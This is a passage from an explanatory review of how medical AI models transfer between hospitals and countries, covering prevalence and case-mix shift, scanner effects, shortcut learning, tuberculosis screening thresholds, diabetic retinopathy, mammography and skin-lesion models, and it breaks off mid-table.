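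Differences this large exist even within one country. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) compared chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share of X-rays labelled with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% in Indiana University's network. The slope of observed rates against predicted risks, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model, was 0.047 for a model moved from Mount Sinai to the NIH and 10.4 for one moved the other way.

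A hospital can notice a change in prevalence without local diagnoses, because the share of patients the model flags changes too (from 18% to 10.8% in the example). But this works only if sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, and prevalence rarely changes alone. For example, a country may have few advanced cancers because a screening programme finds cancers early, when they are harder to see, which can lower the model's sensitivity.

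### Case mix

If a hospital differs only in seeing more patients of certain kinds, p(y|x) is unchanged and the model's predicted risks remain correct, but its discrimination can still fall sharply. Suppose a model sorts patients into a low-risk group, 2% of whom have the disease, and a high-risk group, 30% of whom have it, and both figures are exactly right everywhere. The AUROC is 0.76 at a general clinic with equal numbers in each group, but 0.56, barely better than chance, at a referral hospital where 90% of patients are in the high-risk group. Most patients at the referral hospital have the same score, so the model cannot rank them against each other. Researchers who looked only at the AUROC would wrongly conclude that the model had learned something false about the disease.

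Castro and colleagues note that a model can be used safely under this kind of shift only if its training data covered the kinds of patients it will be applied to. A model trained only on adults, for example, is not guaranteed to work for children.

Real changes in case mix usually damage calibration as well. *External Validation of Clinical Risk Scores and Machine Learning Models* tested models that predict major heart complications within 30 days of non-cardiac surgery. Patients at the new hospitals were older than those in the development data (median age 72 versus 65) and had more emergency operations (48.7% versus 15.8%). Complications were also more common (10.1% versus 3.8%), and every model and risk score underestimated the risk. A model that included age and emergency surgery and had learned their effects correctly would have predicted higher risk for these patients, so the shortfall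 suggests that the models lacked some cause of risk or had learned its effect wrongly.

A different case mix can also raise the number of false alarms. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a neural network that researchers tested on older trauma patients. Its sensitivity was similar to that in the original test (86% versus 85%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so false alarms rose from 6 to 30 per 100 healthy patients. The review suggests that age-related changes in anatomy or poorer scans may have caused the drop. Age and emergency status are easy to compare between hospitals without diagnoses, but comparing disease stage requires confirmed local cases.

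### Equipment and image capture

A different scanner can produce a different image of the same body. This often reduces the model's discrimination, because the features it relies on become fainter or look different. It can also push all scores up or down, so the usual decision threshold flags too many or too few patients, even if the model still ranks them well.

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, tested seven models that classify soft tissue tumours from microscope slides. They trained the models on slides stained and scanned at one British hospital. The three best models averaged 92% to 94% accuracy across the 14 diagnoses on other slides from that hospital, and 84% to 87% on 813 slides stained at many different hospitals. A conventional neural network, included as a baseline, fell from 82% to 47%. The outside slides came from different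 patients, so harder cases may explain part of the loss.

Another experiment in the study isolated the effect of the scanner. The researchers scanned the same slides on three brands of machine, trained separate classifiers on each set of scans and tested them all on scans from one brand. Four of the seven models did noticeably worse when the training and test scanners differed, but two of the strongest, TITAN and UNI-v2, remained steady. One hospital had stained every slide, so a change of country did not cause the losses. Correcting for outside staining could take little extra data, since adding 121 slides from other laboratories to the training data significantly improved accuracy on outside slides for four of the seven models.

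*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* reports that, in a simulation with retinal photographs, performance dropped considerably on poor-quality images and on patients with other illnesses, and that hospitals may not routinely assess either. A hospital's routine records may therefore not show a change in image quality, but the change can be detected by comparing the brightness, sharpness and colour of the images directly with those in the development data.

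### Shortcut learning

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but has no medical connection to it. The marks that a hospital's equipment and procedures leave on an image are a common example. These marks help the model predict the disease if one hospital in the training data has many more patients with the disease than another, but they are useless or misleading in a third hospital.

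Zech and colleagues found that a neural network could identify the hospital system behind more than 99.9% of X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test data. A network trained on both hospitals to detect pneumonia reached 0.931 on that data, but much of this came from telling the hospitals apart. Its AUROC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone, 0.733 on the NIH's alone and 0.815 in Indiana.

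To check this explanation, the researchers drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only the share with pneumonia. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test data. When the share was roughly ten times higher at one hospital than at the other, the network's score on its own test data rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the exact size of the loss there is uncertain, but the controlled comparison makes the cause fairly clear.

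*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of tumour slides and genetic data from many hospitals. A neural network identified which hospital had submitted a slide, with an average AUROC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A model given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so most of the signal probably came from how hospitals stained and scanned the tissue. Adjusting the colours of the slides reduced the signal only modestly.

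Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours. In ordinary cross-validation, slides from one hospital could appear in both the training and the test data. In a stricter version, all of a hospital's slides went into either the training or the test data. The stricter test lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average, and 20 of the 56 characteristics that had seemed predictable no longer were. The AUROC for predicting genetic ancestry from breast cancer slides fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is chance. The network had apparently learned which hospitals treated many Black patients. Accuracy barely changed for characteristics that pathologists can see in the tissue, such as tumour grade. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter test can also hide a real biological association if it occurs at only one hospital, so networks recognising hospitals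 may not explain all of the decline.

Both studies trained networks for particular tasks. Pathology has since moved towards foundation models, which developers pretrain on large collections of unlabelled slides and then adapt to many tasks. The hospital signature remains in these models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a test of ten foundation models in which the hospital could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy for nine of them. It also cites a comparison of 20 models in which those with more training data tended to be more robust, but none was fully robust.

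A detectable hospital signature harms accuracy only if the model uses it. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues tested this in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), using six foundation models and four sets of cancer slides, each set from two hospitals. They built training sets in which diagnosis and hospital were at first unrelated, then increasingly linked, until each diagnosis came from as few hospitals as possible. The test slides never had this link. Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, substantially for most models. CONCH and KEEP, two models trained on text as well as images, were notably robust on breast cancer slides. ComBat, a standard statistical correction for hospital differences, made results worse in 34 of 48 combinations.

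The danger is therefore greatest when developers pool data from places with very different disease rates, such as tuberculosis X-rays mostly from South Africa and healthy X-rays mostly from Norway. Newer training methods reduce the hospital signature in images. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised every tested model's score on an index of how far the model treats images as similar because of tissue type rather than hospital. The gains ranged from 0.048 to 0.366, and the fine-tuned models converged on about 0.9.

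Shortcuts can also be hard to detect. Some Covid-19 detectors relied on text markers and the borders of chest X-rays, according to *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*. Researchers can test for shortcuts by covering parts of the image and checking whether the model still works. *Mask of Truth* found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-ray models this way. In glaucoma models, the AUROC did not reveal any, even though the networks could rely on irrelevant parts of the image.

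### The definition of the diagnosis

Sensitivity, specificity and calibration all depend on the reference standard, so they can appear to worsen in a country that defines or confirms the disease differently, even if the patients and images are the same.

Differences in labelling may explain some of the gap between the 34.2% and 1.2% pneumonia rates in the American hospital data. Curators in Indiana labelled X-rays by hand from the radiologists' reports, the NIH used rule-based software, and Zech and colleagues trained an algorithm on 405 reports to label Mount Sinai's images.

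Definitions also change over time. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example that, since 2020, radiologists may have attributed to Covid-19 some patchy shadows they would previously have called bacterial pneumonia. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* compared four network designs on a public dataset from Guangzhou and on data from a hospital in Hainan, another part of China. Doctors at the Hainan hospital combined tests for the infecting organism with X-rays and clinical findings. The average F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was up to 0.19 lower in Hainan, and the score for viral pneumonia was up to 0.32 lower. The patients and equipment also differed, so the stricter diagnosis cannot explain the whole drop.

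Researchers can isolate a difference in definition only if doctors from both countries label the same images. Castro and colleagues see no general way to correct for it without knowing how the definitions differ, and suggest that researchers may have to relabel some of the data.

### Treatment habits and missing inputs

Health records reflect how patients were treated as well as how ill they were. If a hospital sends every pneumonia patient with asthma straight to intensive care and few of them die, a model trained on its records may learn that asthma lowers the risk of death. In a hospital without spare intensive care beds, that model will underestimate the danger for these patients and rank them below others who need less help, so both its calibration and its discrimination will be worse.

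Doctors have many choices in how they treat kidney failure, and *From assistant to collaborator* notes that treatment protocols, thresholds for managing fluid and laboratory reference ranges differ between centres. Only 26.5% of one group of 83 kidney-failure studies in the review included external validation. A hospital can compare its treatment rates with those in the development data before it has any outcome data, but it needs outcome data to learn how much the differences affect the model's accuracy.

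Some inputs may be missing altogether. *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* compares children with suspected appendicitis at two German hospitals. Doctors could see the appendix on ultrasound in 64.5% of patients in Regensburg and 24.3% in Düsseldorf, so any model that uses the diameter of the appendix would lack that measurement for about three-quarters of the Düsseldorf children. *Evaluating AI-driven precision oncology for breast cancer in low- and middle-income countries* (Salazar-Garcés, Morales-Urrutia and colleagues, 2026) describes larger gaps in poorer countries, including incomplete electronic records, little digital pathology and too few laboratories for genetic tests.

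Missing inputs are the easiest problem to detect, since staff only need to count empty fields. Why the inputs are missing matters more than how many are missing. If doctors order an expensive blood test only when they suspect a serious illness, patients without a result are probably less ill, and a model may learn to lower their predicted risk. In a clinic that cannot afford the test, a missing result is unrelated to how ill the patient is, so the same model will underestimate the risk for people who are seriously ill.

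### Ancestry and genomic models

Differences in ancestry matter most directly for models that use DNA. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a trait or disease risk. Researchers estimate these effects in genome-wide association studies, whose participants have mostly been of European ancestry.

Polygenic scores transfer poorly between ancestry groups, and *Polygenic prediction for underrepresented populations through transfer learning* attributes this to two differences between the groups. Some variants are common in one group and rare in another. Also, a variant in the score is often only a marker that is usually inherited with the variant that has the biological effect, and the strength of this link varies between groups. The same marker can therefore indicate a different risk even where the biology is identical, which is a change in p(y|x).

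*Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* tested scores that predict whether someone takes up smoking. It divided Americans into 20 groups by their genetic distance from the people who supplied the data for each score. Across the groups, the correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.96 for the European-derived score, so accuracy fell almost steadily as distance increased. For the African-derived score, the correlation was −0.33.

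*Three open questions in polygenic score portability* reports that genetic distance only weakly predicted how accurate a score was for a given person, and that socioeconomic measures explained the differences about as well. Accuracy can still follow genetic distance closely across large groups, because averaging removes most of the variation between individuals. The pattern also depends on the trait and the measure. For several traits related to immunity, accuracy fell almost to zero at intermediate distances. For type 2 diabetes, positive predictive value stayed roughly constant as distance increased, and sensitivity rose.

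Broad labels such as "African" cover populations that differ greatly. *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function* compared seven scores in a cohort from Malawi. The score based on southern African data explained 0.11% of the variation in kidney function, compared with 0.022% for the western African score, 0.0003% for the eastern African one and 0.007% for one that combined several ancestries. This ordering is consistent with the cohort's genetic similarity to the southern African participants. But even the best score was almost useless for prediction, and its modest statistical significance (p = 0.037) could be due to chance, since seven scores were tested.

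Models of tumour genetics may lose less accuracy in a new country. Salazar-Garcés and colleagues cite one that predicts response to a class of breast cancer drugs, with an AUROC of 0.9956 in 980 patients from TCGA and 0.9795 in 343 patients from a Chinese hospital. The drop is small, although they present it as evidence of decline. It also combines the effect of ancestry with the effects of a different hospital and laboratory, and with the usual drop when a model is tested outside its development data.

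In imaging, a model's accuracy may differ by ancestry partly because the mix of cases differs. Howard and colleagues note that Black women with breast cancer more often have high-grade tumours and tumours that lack the three receptors that common drugs target. A model could be less accurate for them because it performs poorly on those tumours in all patients. Researchers can test this by comparing accuracy between ancestry groups within each tumour type.

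### What a hospital can detect without local diagnoses

Local diagnoses are often slow or expensive to obtain, so a hospital may want to learn what it can from images and model scores alone. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a method for doing this and tested it on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs.

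The method compares the new hospital's data with a reference set of images that represents the patients on whom developers validated the model. It compares both the model's scores and image features from a separate network. If either differs, the method estimates the new prevalence from the scores, resamples the reference set to match it and compares the features again. If the difference disappears, the change in prevalence caused it. If it persists, the images or the patients have changed, and a further check on the scores shows whether prevalence has changed as well.

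The method needs both comparisons. Comparing scores alone detected fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of men to women in the chest X-ray data, and comparing features alone detected fewer than half of the changes in prevalence. With 500 new images, the full method correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time on average and changes of equipment 89% of the time. With 1,000 images, it was right 85% of the time when prevalence and image characteristics changed together.

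The researchers created these shifts by resampling existing datasets, so the definition of the disease never changed. The main limit of any such method is that it cannot detect a change in that definition. If doctors abroad attach a different diagnosis to identical images, the distribution of images, p(x), is the same in both countries, and no test on the images can reveal the difference or any change in how treatment affects outcomes. The method also cannot distinguish a change of patients from a change of scanner. A detected shift does not prove that accuracy has fallen. For example, a change in the ratio of men to women does not lower accuracy if the model works equally well for both.

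### When country stands in for something else

Many comparisons between countries do not establish that the country itself affects accuracy. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of AI systems already in clinical use. The systems were more accurate than clinicians in the country or city where they were developed (82.9% versus 77.3%). Elsewhere, the systems' accuracy was 74.1% and the clinicians' was 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Because "elsewhere" included other cities in the same country, the review shows that the systems lost their advantage outside the place where they were developed, but not that a change of country caused the loss.

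Some datasets make it almost impossible to separate the effect of country from other differences. Roschewitz and colleagues combined retinal photographs from India, France and the United States. The French images were of high quality, while many of the others were poorer and included pictures taken with phones. If a model did worse on the Indian images, the cause could be the camera, the patients or both. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of the 78 masses in the Duke University test data were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and more of them were Black. These differences are large enough to explain a drop in performance between two American universities.

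A model's accuracy can fall between hospitals within one country. The AUROC of a model trained at Mount Sinai dropped from 0.802 there to 0.717 at the NIH. In the stroke example from Alpers and Westphal, by contrast, the expected AUROC fell by only 0.01 in a new European country, under a trial protocol that standardised much of the data. These results suggest that differences in scanner, referral level and disease stage account for much of the apparent effect of geography.

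Researchers can test this more formally when they have diagnoses from both countries. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) estimates how a model's performance would change if only one part of the data changed, such as the age distribution or the relation between signs and disease. Because the order of the changes can affect the result, it uses Shapley values, which average each part's contribution over every possible order. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) more simply splits the change in performance into a part due to different patients and a part due to a different relation between their characteristics and the outcome.

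Both methods require data on the relevant causes and comparable patients in both places. If every patient in Kenya had a portable X-ray and every patient in Germany had a fixed one, no statistical method could separate the effect of the country from that of the machine. A fair test would compare hospitals in the two countries that use the same scanners, receive patients at the same level of referral and see the disease at similar stages. If accuracy still differed, the remaining possible causes would include ancestry and factors that national institutions control, such as diagnostic guidelines, screening and access to treatment. Differences in guidelines and treatment are among the hardest to detect without data on local diagnoses and outcomes.

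## Imaging models tested outside the countries where they were built

Few tests of imaging models abroad match the scanner, level of referral and stage of disease to those in the country where the model was built. Most measure only how well the model works in the new country, without a comparable result from the original one. Tuberculosis software is the best-documented case because independent researchers have run the same versions of the same products in several countries and checked the results against laboratory tests.

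### How much accuracy changes in external tests

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* covers six models that researchers tested both on their original data and at other institutions between 2022 and 2025. All six read CT or MRI scans.

| Task | Measure | Original test | External test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, influenza or neither, chest CT | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.90 |
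| Prostate cancer, MRI | AUROC | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Nasopharynx (upper throat), MRI | AUROC | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions, brain MRI | AUROC | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Type of bone metastasis, CT | Accuracy | 92.3% | 91.1% |
| Neck fractures, CT | Specificity | 94% | 70% |

Performance barely changed in five of the six models. The exception, the fracture model mentioned earlier, had the smallest external test, with 50 patients who had a fracture and 50 who did not. Its specificity of 70% means it correctly identified 35 of the 50 patients without a fracture. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82%, so specificity could have fallen by as little as 12 percentage points or as much as 39. The patients were all older, so the test cannot separate the effect of age from that of the hospital or its scanners.

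A stable AUROC can hide changes in sensitivity and specificity. The Covid-19 model kept its AUROC, but its sensitivity fell from 87.9% to 83.4% and its specificity rose from 87.2% to 91.2%. This happens when scores drift downwards and the threshold stays the same. The multiple sclerosis model's performance depended more on its training data than on the change of hospital. Its external AUROC was 0.836 without artificial lesions in the training data and 0.933 with them.

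Six models are too few to estimate a typical drop in performance. The review cites a larger survey of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUROC. "External" in these reviews means another institution, which may be in the same country, so the figures describe how much results vary between hospitals, not the effect of using a model in another country.

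### Tuberculosis on chest X-rays

Tuberculosis software gives each X-ray a score, usually from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. Health workers ask people who score above a threshold for a sputum sample, which a laboratory tests for the bacterium. By December 2024, one South African programme using such software had screened more than 450,000 people from 33 mobile clinics, according to figures quoted in Wits University's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes* (2026).

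Development studies are a poor guide to how tuberculosis imaging software will perform in clinics. *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Artificial Intelligence Methods in Medical Imaging* pooled 13 development studies and 23 clinical ones. Sensitivity was similar, at 94% and 91%, but specificity was 95% in the development studies and 65% in the clinical ones. At these rates, about 35 of every 100 people without tuberculosis would get a needless test in a clinic, compared with 5 in the developers' data.

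Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, compared 12 commercial products on X-rays from South Africa's national survey of 2017 to 2019. The sample included 258 people with tuberculosis, confirmed by culture or a genetic test, and 516 without it. The researchers ran the software themselves, and the developers saw none of the X-rays in the sample. The AUROC was 0.902 for Lunit, from South Korea, 0.897 for Nexus, a Google model sold by a South African company, and 0.878 for qXR, from India. Three products scored below 0.8, and one of the two weakest, RADIFY, came from a South African company. Buying from a local company therefore does not guarantee local accuracy, though companies do not necessarily train their software on local images.

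All 12 products read the same X-rays, so the differences between them come from the software. The comparison cannot show how much accuracy each product lost in South Africa, because there was no matching test in the countries where the companies built them.

#### The same threshold in different countries

The clearest evidence of a change between countries concerns thresholds. Qin and colleagues took the thresholds at which three products had exceeded 95% sensitivity in an earlier evaluation in Viet Nam and applied them to the South African X-rays, using the same software versions.

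| Product | Threshold from Viet Nam | Sensitivity in South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| qXR | 0.441 | 83% |
| InferRead | 0.538 | 76% |
| CAD4TB | 46 | 66% |

The threshold for CAD4TB, a Dutch product, differed most. In an evaluation in Bangladesh, a threshold of 50 out of 100 gave 90% sensitivity. In South Africa the threshold had to be 3 to reach the same sensitivity, and a programme that kept it at 50 would have found only 64% of the people with tuberculosis.

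The South African patients probably had milder or earlier disease. Of those with tuberculosis, 57% reported no symptoms and a quarter had a CAD4TB score of 27 or less. The Bangladeshi evaluation took place at screening centres, where people tend to go because they feel ill. The Vietnamese participants were older, with 72% aged 55 or over compared with 40% in South Africa, and under 1% had HIV, compared with at least 18% in South Africa. HIV can change how tuberculosis looks on an X-ray. The studies establish that thresholds do not transfer, but they cannot show how much each factor contributed, because all of these factors and the X-ray machines differed at once.

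A lower threshold also means more laboratory tests. Suppose a programme X-rays 9,000 people, of whom 180 have tuberculosis, the 2% prevalence that Qin and colleagues modelled. With their figures for CAD4TB, a threshold of 12 would find about 146 of the 180 and send about 2,590 healthy people for testing. A threshold of 3 would find about 162 but send about 3,910 healthy people. Each extra patient found would require about 83 extra tests, which only some programmes can afford.

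#### Differences within one region

Three studies of the same CAD4TB version in southern Africa show how much results can vary within one region. Two took place in South Africa. The third recruited people in Lesotho and South Africa and appears in *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control*, a review of the software's uses in public health.

| People tested | Number | AUROC | Specificity at about 90% sensitivity |
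|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with symptoms, Lesotho and South Africa | 1,392 | 0.87 | 68.2% |
| National survey participants with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray | 774 | 0.84 to 0.86 | 55.7% |
| Participants in five community screening studies, South Africa | 1,439 | 0.83 | 44.9% |

The community result comes from *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025). The national survey was probably one of its five studies, so the two South African results are not fully independent. Even so, specificity at the same sensitivity varied by 23 percentage points within one region and was highest among people with symptoms.

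HIV also lowers accuracy, but it does not explain this ranking, because 48% of participants in the study with the best result had HIV. Scott and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.76 for people with HIV and 0.85 for people without it. The gap between people without symptoms (0.79) and people with them (0.85) was slightly smaller. Qin and colleagues also found lower accuracy in people with HIV, but the difference could have been due to chance, since only 65 of their tuberculosis patients were known to have HIV.

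Past tuberculosis has a much larger effect on false alarms, because it leaves scars that resemble active disease. At a threshold of 0.5, qXR had a specificity of 87.3% in people who had never had tuberculosis and 37.3% in those who had, so it wrongly flagged more than six in ten former patients who were now free of the disease. The same software will therefore raise more false alarms in a country where many people have survived tuberculosis, even if nothing else differs.

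Past tuberculosis seems to matter less for qXR's performance in Uganda. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people with qXR, and only 1.4% reported past tuberculosis, compared with 26% of the South African sample. At a threshold of 0.1, sensitivity was 89.9% and specificity was 83.6%, compared with a specificity of 62.3% at a similar sensitivity in South Africa.

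Part of that gap comes from whom each study included. The South African survey collected sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. This excluded the healthy people whom software most easily classifies as negative, which lowered the measured specificity. It also excluded people with tuberculosis but no symptoms or abnormal X-ray, which probably raised the measured sensitivity.

Sung and colleagues did not test the 43,886 people who scored below 0.1. They assumed, based on another Ugandan study, that 0.1% of them had tuberculosis. If the true share were 0.3%, the AUROC would fall from 0.92 to 0.83, and sensitivity at the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.5 would fall from 79.1% to 65.6%. The assumption about people with nearly normal X-rays can therefore change the accuracy estimates as much as many reported differences between countries.

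The Ugandan team also tried separate thresholds for men and women and for people under and over 40. Tuberculosis was about four times as common in men as in women, so a given score meant a higher risk for a man. A 2% chance of a positive laboratory test corresponded to a score of 0.47 in men under 40 and 0.89 in women aged 40 or over. But separate thresholds raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity.

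The largest failure of a manufacturer's threshold occurred among patients with advanced HIV in Maputo, Mozambique. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* reports that the recommended threshold of 0.5 missed 58 of 116 tuberculosis cases. Specificity was 92%, and 85% of flagged patients had tuberculosis. That share would be far lower in ordinary screening, because nearly half of the patients in this group had the disease. The researchers compared the software's results with the diagnoses in patients' records, which doctors may have reached partly with its help, so even these figures could be too favourable.

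Imaging models have stayed accurate in some foreign tests. In Karachi, Pakistan, researchers tested the tuberculosis models qXR and CAD4TB on 2,370 adults with symptoms, almost all without HIV. *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control* reports a sensitivity of 93% for both, with a specificity of 75% for qXR and 69% for CAD4TB. WHO's 2014 targets for a triage test are 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, so qXR met both and CAD4TB missed the specificity target by one percentage point. Tuberculosis is easiest to see in patients who have symptoms and do not have HIV.

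None of these studies isolated the effect of ancestry. Most participants in the South African survey were Black, but Qin and colleagues had no race data for their sample, so they could not compare groups. Models can infer a patient's race from a chest X-ray with an AUROC above 0.90, but follow-up work cited in *A perspective on AI implementation in medical imaging in LMICs* (Marey, Ambrozaite and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the difference in accuracy between racial groups to how and where staff took the images.

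#### What the World Health Organization advises

Since 2021, WHO has conditionally recommended tuberculosis software as a possible replacement for human readers in people aged 15 and over, and WHO (2025) kept the recommendation unchanged. The evidence for it came from three evaluations in different populations. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* gives accuracy as ranges because the results could not sensibly be pooled.

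WHO does not recommend a single threshold. It notes in its guideline that accuracy varied substantially between settings, even with the same software at the same threshold, and calls for calibrating the threshold for each product in each setting and population. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) describe how to do this in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*. A programme decides what sensitivity it needs, chooses a threshold, and runs a short study among the people it normally screens to check the sensitivity and count the resulting laboratory tests. It repeats the check after any substantial software update.

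Even a short study may need many participants. Both South African teams calculated that a study needs at least 138 confirmed cases to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points. At the rate Sung and colleagues found cases in Uganda, a programme would have to screen about 19,000 people to find that many. Using stored X-rays from an earlier survey, as Qin and colleagues did, is much cheaper, but it requires a survey whose participants resemble the people the programme will screen.

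In June 2025 WHO also approved six specific products after an independent assessment by FIND, a Geneva non-profit that evaluates diagnostic tests, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). Nguyen and colleagues say that FIND's test X-rays come mostly from low- and middle-income countries. Approval helps a country choose a product, but a programme still has to set the threshold locally.

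### Diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can blind people with diabetes. Screening staff photograph the retina and refer patients who show signs of the disease. Google trained an AI system to detect the disease using photographs from the United States and three Indian eye hospitals, then tested it in Thailand.

Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, tested a deep learning system on stored photographs from 7,517 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. The system found 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the programme's own graders, and its specificity was 96%, compared with 98% for the graders. The comparison covered only photographs clear enough to grade.

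That restriction mattered once the system reached clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor et al., 2020) describes its use at 11 Thai clinics. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Nurses often worked in rooms they could not darken, and slow internet connections delayed the results. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse saw nothing wrong. If each photograph came from a different healthy patient, the clinics would refer about 24 in every 100 patients, compared with about 4 in the test on stored images.

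Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, then followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For disease that threatened sight, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the retina specialists who checked the photographs. Staff referred 31.5% of patients because of suspected disease, unreadable photographs or poor eyesight. Together, the Thai studies suggest that the model's grading transferred well and that most of the difficulty lay in taking usable photographs and arranging follow-up. None compared Thai patients with patients elsewhere on the same cameras, so they cannot show whether Thai eyes were harder or easier to grade.

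Gulshan, Rajan and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of a Deep-Learning Algorithm vs Manual Grading*, tested Google's system on 3,049 patients at two Indian hospitals. Sensitivity was 88.9% and specificity 92.2% at one hospital, and 92.1% and 95.2% at the other. Both hospitals had contributed photographs to the training data, so the study tested the system on new patients but not at new hospitals.

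The stronger test of whether a model works in a new population took place in Zambia. In *Artificial intelligence using deep learning to screen for referable and vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy in Africa*, Bellemo, Lim and colleagues (2019) tested a model trained on patients in Singapore, most of them of Chinese, Malay or Indian ancestry. Among 1,574 Zambians with diabetes, it detected disease needing referral with an AUROC of 0.973, a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 89.0%. The model ranked patients well despite the differences in country, ancestry and health system, possibly because signs of retinopathy such as small bleeds look much the same in different populations.

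There is less evidence on AI systems for children's eye diseases. In *Clinical Performance and Implementation of AI-Enabled Paediatric Ophthalmic Screening*, Somerville, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found only 12 studies, which had little external validation and no analysis of accuracy across population groups.

### Breast screening

In the best-known transfer of a mammography model between countries, McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues trained a version of Google's model only on British mammograms and tested it on 3,097 American women (*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, 2020). Its false positive rate was 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the radiologists who had originally read the images, and its rate of missed cancers was 8.1 points lower. For a version also trained on American data, the reductions were 5.7 and 9.4 points.

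The mammography model kept most of its advantage over American radiologists, although Britain screens women every three years and American women usually attend every one or two. The American data came from a single academic hospital, and 22% of the women had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. Most of the mammograms in both countries came from one manufacturer's machines, so differences between machines, a common cause of failure, were largely absent.

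A study within Britain suggests how much equipment may matter. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial product on three years of mammograms from one regional screening programme. At the supplier's threshold, the product would have recalled 48% of women for further tests, compared with the 5% the programme actually recalled. A locally chosen threshold reduced this to 13%. When the programme upgraded the software on its mammography machines, the product's recall rate roughly tripled. The region and the screening rules stayed the same, so the change can be attributed to equipment, unlike in the transatlantic study.

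Mirai, a model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from a mammogram, has been tested in Asia and Latin America. In *Multi-Institutional Validation of a Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model*, Yala, Mikhael and colleagues (2021) trained the model at Massachusetts General Hospital and tested it on 62,185 patients at seven hospitals. The concordance index, which resembles the AUROC but takes account of when cancers appear, was 0.75 at the home hospital, 0.79 in Taiwan and 0.84 at a cancer hospital in Barretos, Brazil. The higher figures abroad do not show that the model works better for Brazilian or Taiwanese women, because cancers already visible on the mammogram are easier to predict and hospitals differ in how many of them they see. The index also measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk, not whether the predicted risks were correct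 in Brazil.

### Skin images

Ancestry is a more direct concern for skin models than for other imaging models, because skin colour is part of the image. Dermatologists often describe skin colour with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest).

In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled 656 photographs of biopsy-diagnosed skin lesions from 570 patients at Stanford and used them to test three models that separate malignant from benign lesions. The models had AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.67 on these photographs, compared with the roughly 0.9 reported for each on earlier data.

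| Model | AUROC, types I and II | AUROC, types V and VI |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 |
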